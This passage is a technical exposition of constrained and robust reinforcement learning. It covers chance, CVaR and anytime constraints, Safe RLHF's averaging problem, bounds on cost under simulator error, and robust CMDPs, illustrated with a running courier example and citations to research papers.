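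The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics and a bound on the time between failure becoming unavoidable and failure occurring. The required penalty can grow exponentially with this delay, because discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late. In one example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot on a shelf has a badly designed reward that is negative on most of the shelf and positive while the robot falls. With a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2 and a discounting time scale of 1, their formula gives a required penalty of about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time and about 39 if it lasts three. The guarantee also requires that some policy can avoid failure. If every policy carries some risk, they recommend a constraint that bounds the risk, and they expect penalties to make the policy worse at its task.

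Penalizing only the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit, instead of each collision, removes the tie. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which concerns language models, subtracts a fixed multiple of $\max(J_c(\pi) - d,\, 0)$ from the reward. For the courier, if the multiple is above 20, the only optimal choice is to take the short route exactly a quarter of the time. But this is the constrained optimum again, and the spread and bunched policies still tie over a 20-delivery day.

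### Constraints on bad outcomes

Other constraints can allow one of these policies and rule out the other. The table compares them with a third policy, which takes the short route until the first collision of the day and the long route after that.

| Policy | Reward per day | Expected collisions per day | Days with more than one collision | Average collisions on the worst 5% of days | Most collisions possible in a day |
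|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 140 | 1 | 26% | 3.1 | 5 |
| Bunched | 140 | 1 | 23% | 6.6 | 20 |
| Stop after one | 139.8 | 0.99 | 0% | 1 | 1 |

**Chance constraints** limit the probability of a violation. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) combines a cost budget $d$ with an allowed violation probability $\delta$, so that the constraint takes the form

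$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) > d\Big) \le \delta.$$

A joint chance constraint requires instead that the system stay inside a safe set $\mathcal{X}^s$ for the whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\Pr\big(s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N \in \mathcal{X}^s\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Both limit how often violations happen, but not how bad they are. The bunched policy has fewer days with more than one collision than the spread policy, so it does better on that measure even though its bad days are much worse.

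Whether an episode violates the constraint depends on its whole path, so policies may need more information than the current state. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) describes how engineers have traditionally avoided this by using Boole's inequality to replace the joint limit with a separate limit for each step. For example, a 5% limit over 100 steps can become 0.05% per step. This is conservative, because a single path that is unsafe for ten steps counts ten times.

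Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) show in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* that chance constraints can also create an incentive to fail on purpose. They simulated a robot that had to reach a target within 15 steps while avoiding obstacles, with at least 60% probability and as little movement as possible. The standard optimal policy used the permitted failures to reduce movement, often by keeping the robot near the start. In the simplest of four environments, its failed runs used 0.96 units of movement on average, compared with 16.38 for its successful runs. Most of these failures were failures to reach the target, which counted as violations even without a crash.

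Schmid and colleagues propose counting movement only in safe runs, and only in as many of them as the constraint requires. In an environment with scattered round obstacles, this lowered the average movement of successful runs from 9.21 to 7.04. The new objective can also make policies equally optimal even though some are safer than others. Suppose one action needs no movement and is always unsafe, another needs one unit of movement and is safe half the time, and the required probability of safety is 25%. Under the standard objective, the only optimal policy is to choose each action half the time, which is safe 25% of the time. Under the new objective, always choosing the second action is equally good and is safe 50% of the time, because the extra safe runs don't affect the score. A second optimisation can then pick the safest of the tied policies. They found no measurable ties in their longer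 simulations.

The new method has to track the cost so far as well as the robot's position, which gave a grid of 50 × 50 × 225 states. Solving the problem for one value of the multiplier took 80 to 110 seconds, and the time grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Reinforcement learning avoids the grid, but it took 91 to 132 minutes and found worse policies in three of the four environments. Greater safety also reduced performance. In an environment where the robot could take a shortcut through a narrow gap, raising the probability of success from 46% to 96% increased the average movement of successful runs by 37%.

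**Conditional value at risk** (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst outcomes. If $Q_C(q)$ is the cost that a share $q$ of episodes does not exceed, the constraint is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C) = \frac{1}{1-\beta}\int_\beta^1 Q_C(q)\,dq \;\le\; d.$$

With $\beta = 0.95$, CVaR is the average over the worst 5% of episodes, which is 3.1 collisions for the spread policy and 6.6 for the bunched one. It therefore reflects how severe the worst episodes are, which a chance constraint does not measure. CVaR is never lower than the ordinary average, so the same limit $d$ is stricter when applied to CVaR. If the courier had to keep the average over its worst 5% of single deliveries to 0.05 collisions, it could take the short route only 1.25% of the time, and its reward per delivery would fall from 7 to 6.05. Estimating CVaR also takes more data, because only the worst episodes count.

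**Anytime constraints** require the accumulated cost to stay within a budget $B$ at every moment, with certainty:

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{t} c_k \le B \ \text{ for every } t\Big) = 1.$$

McMahan and Zhu (2024) prove in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that policies designed for expected-cost or chance constraints can exceed such a limit by an arbitrarily large amount. With $B = 1$, the courier does best if it stops taking the short route after its first collision. It then loses only 0.2 of its 140 units of daily reward. To do this, it has to know whether it has already had a collision. Otherwise it could risk the short route only once a day and would earn 124.

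In general, anytime constraints are hard to satisfy efficiently. McMahan and Zhu show that the problem is NP-complete even with one state and two actions, because it contains the knapsack problem. Each step offers an item whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost, and the budget is the weight limit. With two or more constraints, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard. If the costs need only a few digits of precision, adding the accumulated cost to the state turns the task into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem that algorithms can solve efficiently. In many other cases, approximations can match the best reward if the designer accepts a small violation of the constraints. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a related method, Sauté RL, which adds the remaining budget to the state.

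The best reward under an anytime constraint can also change sharply when a cost changes slightly. If each collision cost 1.01 instead of 1, a budget of 1 would rule out the short route completely, and the courier's daily reward would drop from 139.8 to 120.

### Very safe answers that offset unsafe ones

Safe RLHF applies an expected-cost limit to language models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safe RLHF learns a reward $R(x,y)$ for the helpfulness of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and a separate cost $C(x,y)$ for its harmfulness. Safe answers have a cost of zero or below and unsafe answers a positive cost. The constraint, with the limit set to zero, is

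$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le 0,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the resulting problem "safety compensation". If a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5 and the model satisfies the constraint, but one of its two answers is unsafe. Markov's inequality gives no protection here, because the costs can be negative. An extremely safe answer to one user makes room for a harmful answer to another.

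In experiments by Peng and colleagues, a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters had an average cost of −6.92 after Safe RLHF training, well below the limit of 0, yet the cost model rated 23% of its answers unsafe. In another experiment, they started with a model that met the limit on average although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the expected-cost limit did not make it safer.

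Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces $C(x,y)$ with $\max(C(x,y), 0)$, so that safe answers can no longer offset unsafe ones. On the same Llama model, RePO reduced the share of unsafe answers to 9%, and the model's helpfulness score rose slightly instead of falling. But the average cost also fell, to −12.43, so RePO made the model safer overall as well as reducing compensation. Safe RLHF reached a similar average, −12.50, on a different model, Alpaca-7B, and also left about 9% of answers unsafe. The experiments show that meeting the average limit is not enough to prevent unsafe answers, but they don't show how much ending compensation contributed to RePO's improvement.

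*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly that a model with a higher average cost can give unsafe answers less often. Its method constrains the whole distribution of costs relative to a reference model and can give extra weight to the worst answers. The version that uses CVaR gave safe answers 97% of the time, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, even though its average cost was higher. Its answers also won fewer comparisons on helpfulness. The safety ratings came from the cost model used in training. With a different judge and a separate set of harmful prompts, the CVaR version won 28.6% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 24.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs.

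Chittepu and colleagues take the worst cases from the pooled answers to all prompts, so a rare kind of prompt can still get bad answers if it makes up a small part of those cases. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a form of CVaR computed from the worst answers to each prompt separately, but applies it to the reward and not to a separate cost.

Entesari and Fazlyab use a chance constraint when fine-tuning a model for a new task. The log-probability of the desired safe answer may drop by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of a set of safety examples. Gradient methods can't handle a count of violations, so the algorithm replaces it with a smooth upper bound. With the settings in their main experiments, this bound simplifies to requiring that the average drop, with improvements counted as zero, be at most 0.005. This is much stricter than the original constraint.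 If the log-probability dropped by 0.2 on 5% of the examples and stayed the same on the rest, the model would meet the original constraint but fail this one. In practice, the method works much like RePO's rectified average.

Some successors to Safe RLHF still limit the average cost. HC-RLHF, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists as a successor, requires high confidence that the constraint holds. As Chittepu and colleagues describe it, HC-RLHF constrains the expected cost, so it guards against errors in estimating the average but not against safe answers compensating for harmful ones. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* defends the expected-cost limit by arguing that a limit on every answer would make training depend on the single worst violation, which it calls brittle. In August 2026, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* still described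 the expected-cost version as the standard objective for constrained RLHF.

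## How far the cost can rise when the environment changes

Even a policy that causes none of these harms in training can exceed its budget if the environment changes. Suppose the courier has learned to take the short route a quarter of the time, and heavier traffic then changes that route's collision probability from 0.20 to $q$. The policy stays the same, so its expected cost becomes $0.25q$ collisions per delivery. This equals the budget of 0.05 when $q = 0.20$, so any rise in $q$ puts the policy over budget. When $q = 0.30$, the cost is 0.075, or 50% over. The courier still earns 7 per delivery, so a firm that monitors only reward would not notice the extra collisions.

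This effect is easy to calculate because each delivery involves one decision. When a robot makes thousands of decisions in a row, each one affects which states it reaches later, so researchers can usually only put an upper bound on the rise in cost.

### Changed dynamics and starting states

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, give a bound for a policy that moves from a simulator to the real world while the cost function stays the same. It uses total variation distance, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. For example, if the short route's collision probability rises from 0.20 to 0.30, the distance between the old and new outcomes is 0.10. The policy's expected cost can change by at most

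$$\varepsilon(\pi) = \frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big(\varepsilon_0 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_T(\pi)\Big).$$

- $c_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost of one step, so $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is the highest possible discounted cost of a whole run.
- $\varepsilon_0$ is the total variation distance between the old and new starting distributions.
- $\varepsilon_T(\pi)$ is the distance between the old and new next-state distributions, averaged over the state-action pairs that the policy visits in the simulator.
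- $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is the discounted number of transitions at which the two environments can diverge.

The bound comes from an exact formula. Let $V(s)$ be the policy's expected discounted cost from state $s$ onward in the new environment. Imagine a run that follows the old dynamics for the first $k$ transitions and the new dynamics after that. Increasing $k$ by one changes the dynamics of a single transition, and the effect on expected cost depends only on how $V$ differs between the next states that the old and new dynamics produce. Adding up these effects gives

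$$J_c^{\text{new}}(\pi) - J_c^{\text{old}}(\pi) = \sum_s \big(\mu^{\text{new}}(s) - \mu^{\text{old}}(s)\big)V(s) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho_\pi^{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(P^{\text{new}}(s' \mid s,a) - P^{\text{old}}(s' \mid s,a)\big)V(s')\Big].$$

The first term is the effect of the starting states. When the delivery firm's share of city starts doubled, a tenth of the starting probability moved to the city, where there are 20 more collisions per 100 days, so the cost rose by $0.10 \times 20 = 2$. The second term is the effect of the dynamics. Tangri and Calliess get the bound by replacing every difference in $V$ with the largest possible difference, $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

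For example, suppose the highest cost is 1 per step, $\gamma = 0.99$, the starting states stay the same, and the average distance between the next-state distributions is 0.001. The highest possible discounted cost is 100, and the extra cost can be as much as $100 \times 99 \times 0.001 = 9.9$. The Safety Gym budget of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 comes to about 2.5 after discounting, if the unsafe steps are evenly spread. The bound therefore allows a policy that exactly meets this budget in the simulator to cost about five times as much in use, even though the simulated and real next-state distributions overlap by 99.9% on average.

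The bound depends heavily on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same error allows a rise of 0.09 out of a possible 10, or less than 1%. With $\gamma = 0.999$, it allows a rise of 999 out of a possible 1,000, so the bound gives almost no information.

### How small errors compound

An error in the dynamics can do much more damage than an equally small error in the cost function, because a wrong transition can change every step that follows, while a misjudged cost affects only one step. In the example above, misjudging the cost of every step by 0.001 would change the total cost by at most 0.1, compared with 9.9 for the transition error.

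*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) bounds how simulation errors compound. After $H$ steps, the distance between the simulated and real state distributions is at most $H$ times the error per step, and never more than 1. An error of 0.001 per step could therefore put 10% of the probability on the wrong states after 100 steps and all of it after 1,000.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that simple addition overstates the problem, because probability that is already in the wrong place can't go wrong again. If the two environments agree on at least 99.9% of the next-state probability in every state, they still agree on at least $0.999^t$ of it after $t$ steps. This is 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. For a transition error of at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, their bound on the change in cost is

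$$\frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma} - \frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With the numbers above, this comes to 9.0 instead of 9.9. With $\gamma = 0.999$, it is about 500 instead of 999.

Lobel and Parr construct a pair of environments that reaches their bound, which proves that no smaller bound is possible. In their example, restated in terms of cost, the policy stays in a harmless state forever in the simulator, but in reality it has a 0.1% chance at each step of falling into a state that costs 1 at every step from then on. Their bound requires the error to be small in every state, but Tangri and Calliess limit only the average error. Suppose a simulator is perfect except that it misses a 10% chance of permanent failure at the first transition. Because that transition has 1% of the discounted weight, the average error is still 0.001, but the extra cost is exactly 9.9.

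Other environments with the same average error have much smaller effects:

| Difference between simulator and reality | Change in discounted cost |
|---|---|
| Reality adds a 10% chance of permanent failure at the first transition | +9.9 |
| Reality adds a 0.1% chance of permanent failure at every step | +9.0 |
| Reality adds a 0.1% chance at every step of a failure that lasts one step | +0.1 |
| The simulator includes these one-step failures but reality does not | −0.1 |

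The bound can therefore be about 100 times the actual rise, and total variation distance alone is not enough to tell when it is this loose. It measures how much probability moves, but not whether the new states are more dangerous or whether the policy can recover from them. It also does not distinguish changes that raise the cost from changes that lower it. As Tangri and Calliess point out, an inaccurate simulator reduces slack only if it understates the cost.

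### When the size of the error matters

Total variation distance also ignores how far apart two states are. Suppose a simulator predicts a robot's next position with a constant error of 1 cm. The simulated and real next states never coincide, so the total variation distance between their distributions is 1, the largest possible. The bound on the extra cost is then 9,900, even though no policy's cost can exceed 100.

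As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, use Wasserstein distance instead. This is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other, so the robot's error counts as 0.01 m. Their bound covers domain randomisation, which means training across many simulators whose physical parameters $\xi$ are random:

$$J_c^{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[J_c^\xi(\pi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho_\pi^\xi}\big[D_W(P_\xi, P_{\text{real}})(s,a)\big].$$

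The first term is the average cost across the simulators. In the second, $D_W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next-state distributions, and $L_C$ is the Lipschitz constant of the expected future cost $V$, which is the most that $V$ can change per unit of distance between two states. If moving the robot by a metre changes its expected future cost by at most 2, the 1 cm error can add at most $99 \times 2 \times 0.01 = 1.98$.

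The improvement disappears near a cliff edge. If moving 1 cm can make the robot fall, and falling raises the expected future cost by 50, then $L_C$ is at least 5,000 per metre and the bound allows an extra cost of 4,950. One such place makes $L_C$ large, even if the policy rarely goes there.

As and colleagues note that estimating $L_C$ and $D_W$ requires data from the real system, which a designer who trains only in simulation does not have. Their algorithm, SPiDR, therefore estimates the penalty from disagreement between simulators.

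### Disturbed observations

If the true state is $s$ and the sensors report $\hat{s}$, disturbing this one observation changes the expected cost from $s$ by exactly

$$\sum_a \big(\pi(a \mid \hat{s}) - \pi(a \mid s)\big)\,Q_c(s,a),$$

where $Q_c(s,a)$ is the expected discounted cost of taking action $a$ in $s$ and following the undisturbed policy afterwards. For the cost to rise, the error has to change the policy's action probabilities, and it has to shift them towards actions that really are more costly.

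Liu and colleagues turn this into a bound. They assume that the sensor error is at most $b$ and that the policy is smooth, so that changing the observation by a distance $x$ changes the action probabilities by at most $Lx$ in total variation. Disturbing a single observation in state $s$ then raises the expected cost by at most

$$2Lb\,c_{\max}\Big(p_s + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big),$$

where $p_s$ is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state at the next step. The first term in the bracket is the immediate cost, and the second is the worst possible cost afterwards.

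If the sensors can be wrong at every step, the expected cost of a feasible policy is at most

$$d + 2Lb\,c_{\max}\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{4\gamma Lb}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)\Big(\max_s p_s + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

In the middle bracket, the first term adds up the one-step effects, and the second accounts for the different states that a disturbed policy visits. Liu and colleagues derive this bound from the same result that Achiam and colleagues used to analyse CPO.

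Making a policy smoother can greatly reduce the effect of a sensor error. Suppose a car's probability of braking rises evenly from 0 to 1 as the measured distance to an obstacle falls from 10.1 m to 10 m. Then $L$ is 10 per metre, and a 1 cm error can change the braking probability by 0.1. If the rise is spread over 10 m instead, the same error changes the probability by at most 0.001. But smoothness does not guarantee a low cost. The smoother policy also brakes when it doesn't need to and sometimes fails to brake when it should, and even a policy that ignores its sensors completely, and so can't react to obstacles, is perfectly smooth.

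Keeping a policy away from unsafe states is sensible, but Liu and colleagues' bound hardly supports this advice, which they draw from its $p_s$ term. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $c_{\max} = 1$ and $Lb = 0.001$, the one-step bound is 0.198 if the robot can't reach an unsafe state at the next step and 0.200 if some action takes it straight into one. The bound for the whole run uses the highest $p_s$ of any state, so it stays the same wherever the policy goes. The benefit of distance comes from $Q_c$. When a car is 50 m from an obstacle, one wrong action has little effect on expected cost because there is time to correct it, but at 1 m there may not be.

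The bound for the whole run is also loose, allowing a rise of about 28 with the same numbers. Lobel and Parr's theorem limits the rise to 9.1. It applies here because the disturbance changes both the next-state probabilities and the expected cost of each step by at most 0.001. Liu and colleagues call their bound tight because the rise it permits falls to zero when the sensor error or $L$ does. Lobel and Parr prove the stronger property that some pair of environments reaches their bound.

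### Planning to a lower budget

A policy trained to a budget of $d - m$ instead of $d$ has a slack of at least $m$, so it stays feasible if its cost rises by at most $m$. Combining this with the bound for changed dynamics gives

$$d - J_c^{\text{new}}(\pi) \ge m - \varepsilon(\pi).$$

Tangri and Calliess prove a version of this with an extra deduction for costs incurred after the steps that their deployment test observes. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a similar condition for policies learned from recorded data. The error in predicting each step's cost, multiplied by the number of steps, must be smaller than the margin. With 1,000 steps and a margin of 5, for example, the error must be below 0.005 per step.

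For a small margin, the lost reward is approximately the Lagrange multiplier times $m$. The courier's multiplier is 20, so planning to the budget of 0.04 considered earlier reduces its reward by $20 \times 0.01 = 0.2$. In return, the courier stays within the original budget of 0.05 as long as $q$ is at most 0.25. Larger margins protect against larger changes:

| Margin $m$ | Planned budget | Share of short routes | Reward | Highest $q$ within the original budget |
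|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 25% | 7 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 20% | 6.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.017 | 0.033 | 16.7% | 6.67 | 0.30 |
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 12.5% | 6.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 5% | 6.2 | 1.00 |

The margin protects the courier by creating slack. It also reduces the rise in cost, because a courier that takes the short route less often is less affected by a change in that route. If the share of short routes had stayed at 25%, a slack of 0.01 would have been enough only for $q$ up to 0.24.

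The courier loses the same amount of reward for each unit of margin, but in other problems, such as the drone problem described earlier, the loss per unit grows as the budget gets tighter. In a finite CMDP, the best achievable reward is a concave function of the budget, so a margin of $m$ lowers it by at least $m$ times the multiplier at the original budget, and possibly by much more. Fan and colleagues prove a similar approximation for small changes to a given policy, with an error that grows at most with the square of the slack.

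A margin that covers the worst case is often impossible. In the example with an average transition error of 0.001, the margin would have to be 9.9, but the whole budget is only about 2.5. For a margin of 1 to cover the worst case, the simulator's average error would have to be about 0.0001 or less. To justify a margin that doesn't cover the worst case, a designer needs evidence about which errors the simulator makes and whether the policy can recover from them.

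### Whether having no slack causes the failure

Liu and colleagues conclude from their lemma that the optimal policy of a tempting problem "will be vulnerable as it is on the safety boundary". Such a policy is vulnerable in the sense that any rise in cost takes it over the limit, but being on the boundary does not itself make the cost rise.

In an example from As and colleagues, a system chooses one of two actions and then moves permanently to a state that brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, or to a state that brings neither. In one version, the first action leads to the costly state with probability 0.51 in every simulator and 0.52 in reality. For the second action, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.51. The budget is 50.49, which is exactly the simulated cost of the first action when $\gamma = 0.99$.

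The expected cost of both actions rises by 0.99, the maximum under the Wasserstein bound. The first action has no slack, so it ends up over budget, at 51.48. The second has a slack of 0.99, so it ends up exactly at the budget. Training selects the first action because it yields more reward.

A policy with no slack can also stay within budget after a change that puts a policy with slack over it. Suppose roadworks move traffic from the courier's short route to its long one, so that the collision probability falls from 0.20 to 0 on the short route and rises from 0 to 0.06 on the long one. The optimal courier, which had no slack, takes the long route with probability 0.75, so its expected cost is now $0.75 \times 0.06 = 0.045$, which is within the budget of 0.05. A courier that always takes the long route had a slack of 0.05, but its expected cost is now 0.06, which exceeds the budget.

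Faulty sensors have no effect on the optimal courier, because it takes the short route a quarter of the time whatever it observes. More generally, Liu and colleagues' limit on the rise in cost applies to any policy with the same smoothness, whether or not it has slack. They use the budget only in the last step of their proof, which relies on a feasible policy costing at most $d$ before the disturbance.

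Experiments by Liu and colleagues also show that a disturbance can greatly change behaviour without making it less safe. One of their attacks chooses sensor errors that change the policy's action probabilities as much as possible. It reduced reward considerably but often did not raise the cost. They suggest that the loss of reward may have kept the robots away from dangerous areas.

However, optimality is indirectly linked to the size of the rise. An optimal policy uses its budget on risky actions that earn more reward, so it is especially exposed if those actions turn out riskier than expected. When the short route's collision probability rises to $q$, the cost of a courier that takes this route with probability $p$ rises by $p(q - 0.20)$. The optimal courier has the highest $p$ of all the feasible couriers, so it has both the largest rise and the least slack.

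## Optimising against the worst environment in a set

A designer who can't predict how the environment will change may still be able to say how far it could change. Suppose the firm expects the collision probability $q$ on the courier's short route to stay between 0.20 and 0.30. It can then look for a policy that stays within budget at every value in that range. This problem is called a robust constrained Markov decision process, or robust CMDP. Its uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ is the collection of environments against which the method plans, and the goal is

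$$\max_\pi \; \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}} J_r(\pi,P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{U}} J_c(\pi,P) \le d.$$

A policy's reward is therefore its lowest expected reward in any environment in the set, and its cost is its highest expected cost.

For the courier, the worst environment is $q = 0.30$. Taking the short route with probability $p$ then has an expected cost of $0.30p$, so $p$ can be at most one sixth to stay within the budget of 0.05. The robust courier earns 6.67 per delivery instead of 7. Planning with a budget of 0.033, which leaves a margin of 0.017, gave the same policy, but here the designer chooses a range for $q$ and the margin follows from that range.

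The protection covers only environments in the set. The robust courier has no slack at $q = 0.30$, the edge of the set, just as the ordinary optimum has none at $q = 0.20$. At $q = 0.31$, the robust courier's expected cost is 0.0517, above the budget of 0.05.

### Building the set

Most methods include every environment whose next-state probabilities are within some distance of the nominal environment's. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, analyse three such distances: total variation, chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The choice affects whether the set can include failures that the simulator leaves out. A total-variation set includes environments where the system jumps to states that it never reaches in the simulator. A KL or chi-squared set, however large, excludes these environments, because those distances are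 infinite if the simulator gives the jump a probability of zero.

Other sets are finite lists of simulators. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) defines its set with polyhedral and second-order cone constraints, which allow many shapes.

With no restriction on the set, even calculating the worst-case cost of one fixed policy is NP-hard. Most algorithms therefore assume (s,a)-rectangularity, which means that the worst transition for each state-action pair can be chosen separately. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, write such a set as a product of smaller sets $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$, one for each pair. The worst-case cost $V(s)$ from each state then satisfies

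$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{p \in \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s')\Big],$$

which an algorithm can solve by repeated updates, one state at a time. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows how rectangularity makes such methods work and examines how far it is the minimal assumption that does.

The drawback of this convenience is that a rectangular set can include combinations that never happen. In the roadworks example, the collision probabilities on the short and long routes are either 0.20 and 0, or 0 and 0.06. A courier that takes the short route a quarter of the time is within budget in both cases and earns 7. But a rectangular set that contains both cases must also contain one where the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.06. In that case, a courier that takes the short route with probability $p$ has an expected cost of $0.06 + 0.14p$,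 which exceeds the budget of 0.05 for every $p$, so no policy is feasible.

A weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, solves this problem because the set can then link the actions available in the same state. It doesn't help when one physical quantity, such as the grip of the tyres, affects every state at once. In an r-rectangular set, a few shared factors determine all the transitions. Grand-Clément also covers "lightning does not strike twice" sets, which limit how many states can differ from the nominal environment.

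### When no price leads to the optimum

In an ordinary CMDP, one occupancy measure determines both reward and cost. In a robust CMDP, the environment with the lowest reward may not be the one with the highest cost. For example, heavy traffic might delay a delivery car but make serious collisions less likely. Reward and cost then come from different occupancy measures, and the Lagrangian is no longer the value of a single reward $r - \lambda c$ in a single environment. The usual proof of strong duality, on which the guarantees for primal-dual training rely, therefore no longer applies.

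*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which strong duality fails. We can think of its two states as a machine at work and a machine under inspection. The machine receives a reward of 1 for each step at work, and the constraint requires a minimum discounted number of inspection steps. At each working step the machine can request an inspection, which happens at the next step with probability between 0.25 and 0.75. After an inspection it returns to work.

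With a discount factor of 0.5, the discounted steps of a run add up to 2. In any single environment, reward is therefore exactly 2 minus the number of inspections. But the worst environment for reward is the one with the most inspections, and the worst environment for the constraint is the one with the fewest. If the machine requests an inspection with probability $x$ at each working step, the reward and inspections it can guarantee are

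$$\frac{16}{8+3x} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2x}{8+x}.$$

Ma and colleagues calculate the duality gap for a requirement of 1 inspection, which is impossible to meet because no policy can guarantee more than 2/9. A requirement of 0.1 produces a much smaller gap. The score in the table is the guaranteed reward plus about 2.45 times the amount by which guaranteed inspections exceed 0.1.

| Policy | Guaranteed reward | Guaranteed inspections | Score |
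|---|---|---|---|
| Never request | 2 | 0 | 1.755 |
| Request 42% of the time | 1.727 | 0.1 | 1.727 |
| Always request | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.755 |

Requesting an inspection 42% of the time is the best policy that meets the requirement, but no penalty for violating the requirement makes it score highest. At the penalty where never requesting and always requesting tie, it scores less than both. Never requesting scores highest at lower penalties, and always requesting does at higher ones. In the ordinary courier problem, by contrast, the optimum at least ties with the other policies at the right penalty.

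*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) recovers strong duality by letting the program draw a whole policy at random at the start of a run. A machine that always requests inspections in 45% of runs and never does in the rest guarantees an average of 0.1 inspections and a reward of 1.755. Liu and colleagues also randomised over whole policies in their proof about tempting policies, but here, unlike in an ordinary finite CMDP, no policy without memory does as well as the mixture. The mixture's guarantee also holds only on average, and the machine has no inspections in 55% of runs.

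In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) cite Russel and colleagues (2020) and Mankowitz and colleagues (2020) as early users of the Lagrangian approach to robust CMDPs, and prove that this approach can fail even with the right Lagrange multiplier. With only two environments, the reward gradient in one can cancel the cost gradient in the other, so that training stops at a bad policy. The loss in the Lagrangian can be at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$, or about 1.7 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and no total cost can exceed 10.

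### The epigraph method and the error in its proof

The epigraph form avoids prices by turning the reward into another constraint. The 2024 paper's algorithm, EpiRC-PGS, works as follows:

1. Choose a target reward $y$.
2. Measure how far a policy falls short with
$$\Delta_y(\pi) = \max\Big\{\, y - \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}} J_r(\pi,P),\;\; \max_{P\in\mathcal{U}} J_c(\pi,P) - d \,\Big\}.$$
3. Improve the policy by following the gradient of whichever term is larger. The algorithm never adds the two gradients, so they can't cancel in the way described above.
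4. If some policy brings $\Delta_y$ down to zero or below, raise the target. Otherwise lower it. Halve the remaining range each time.

The robust courier can achieve a target of 6.5, because taking the short route 12.5% of the time has a worst-case cost of 0.0375. It can't achieve 6.8, because that requires taking the short route 20% of the time, which has a worst-case cost of 0.06. The search converges to 6.67.

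The paper assumed accurate estimates of worst-case costs and their gradients, and a positive probability of starting in every state. It claimed that EpiRC-PGS finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, in both reward and constraint violation, after about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ worst-case evaluations. In tests on randomly generated environments with five constraints, averaged over 10 runs, EpiRC-PGS quickly found feasible policies that performed well. The Lagrangian methods failed to find a feasible policy in some settings.

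The paper now carries an erratum stating that its main guarantee is incorrect. The epigraph form itself is valid, but step 3 can get stuck. Suppose the courier passes two junctions, and roadworks may reverse their order. At each junction it can leave by the old road or continue on the new one. Leaving at the first junction it meets earns 2, leaving at the second earns 0, and continuing at both earns 3. The courier's state shows which junction it is at, but not whether it has already passed the other. If it continues with probability $x$ at one junction and $y$ at the other, its guaranteed reward is

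$$2 - 2\max(x,y) + 3xy.$$

A courier that always leaves at the first junction earns 2. To guarantee more, it has to continue with a probability above two thirds at both junctions. Any small change to the policy of always leaving lowers the worst-case earnings, so a gradient method stays at 2 and never finds the policy that earns 3. If the order of the junctions were known, the courier could first switch to continuing at the second junction without earning less, and would then earn more by continuing at the first.

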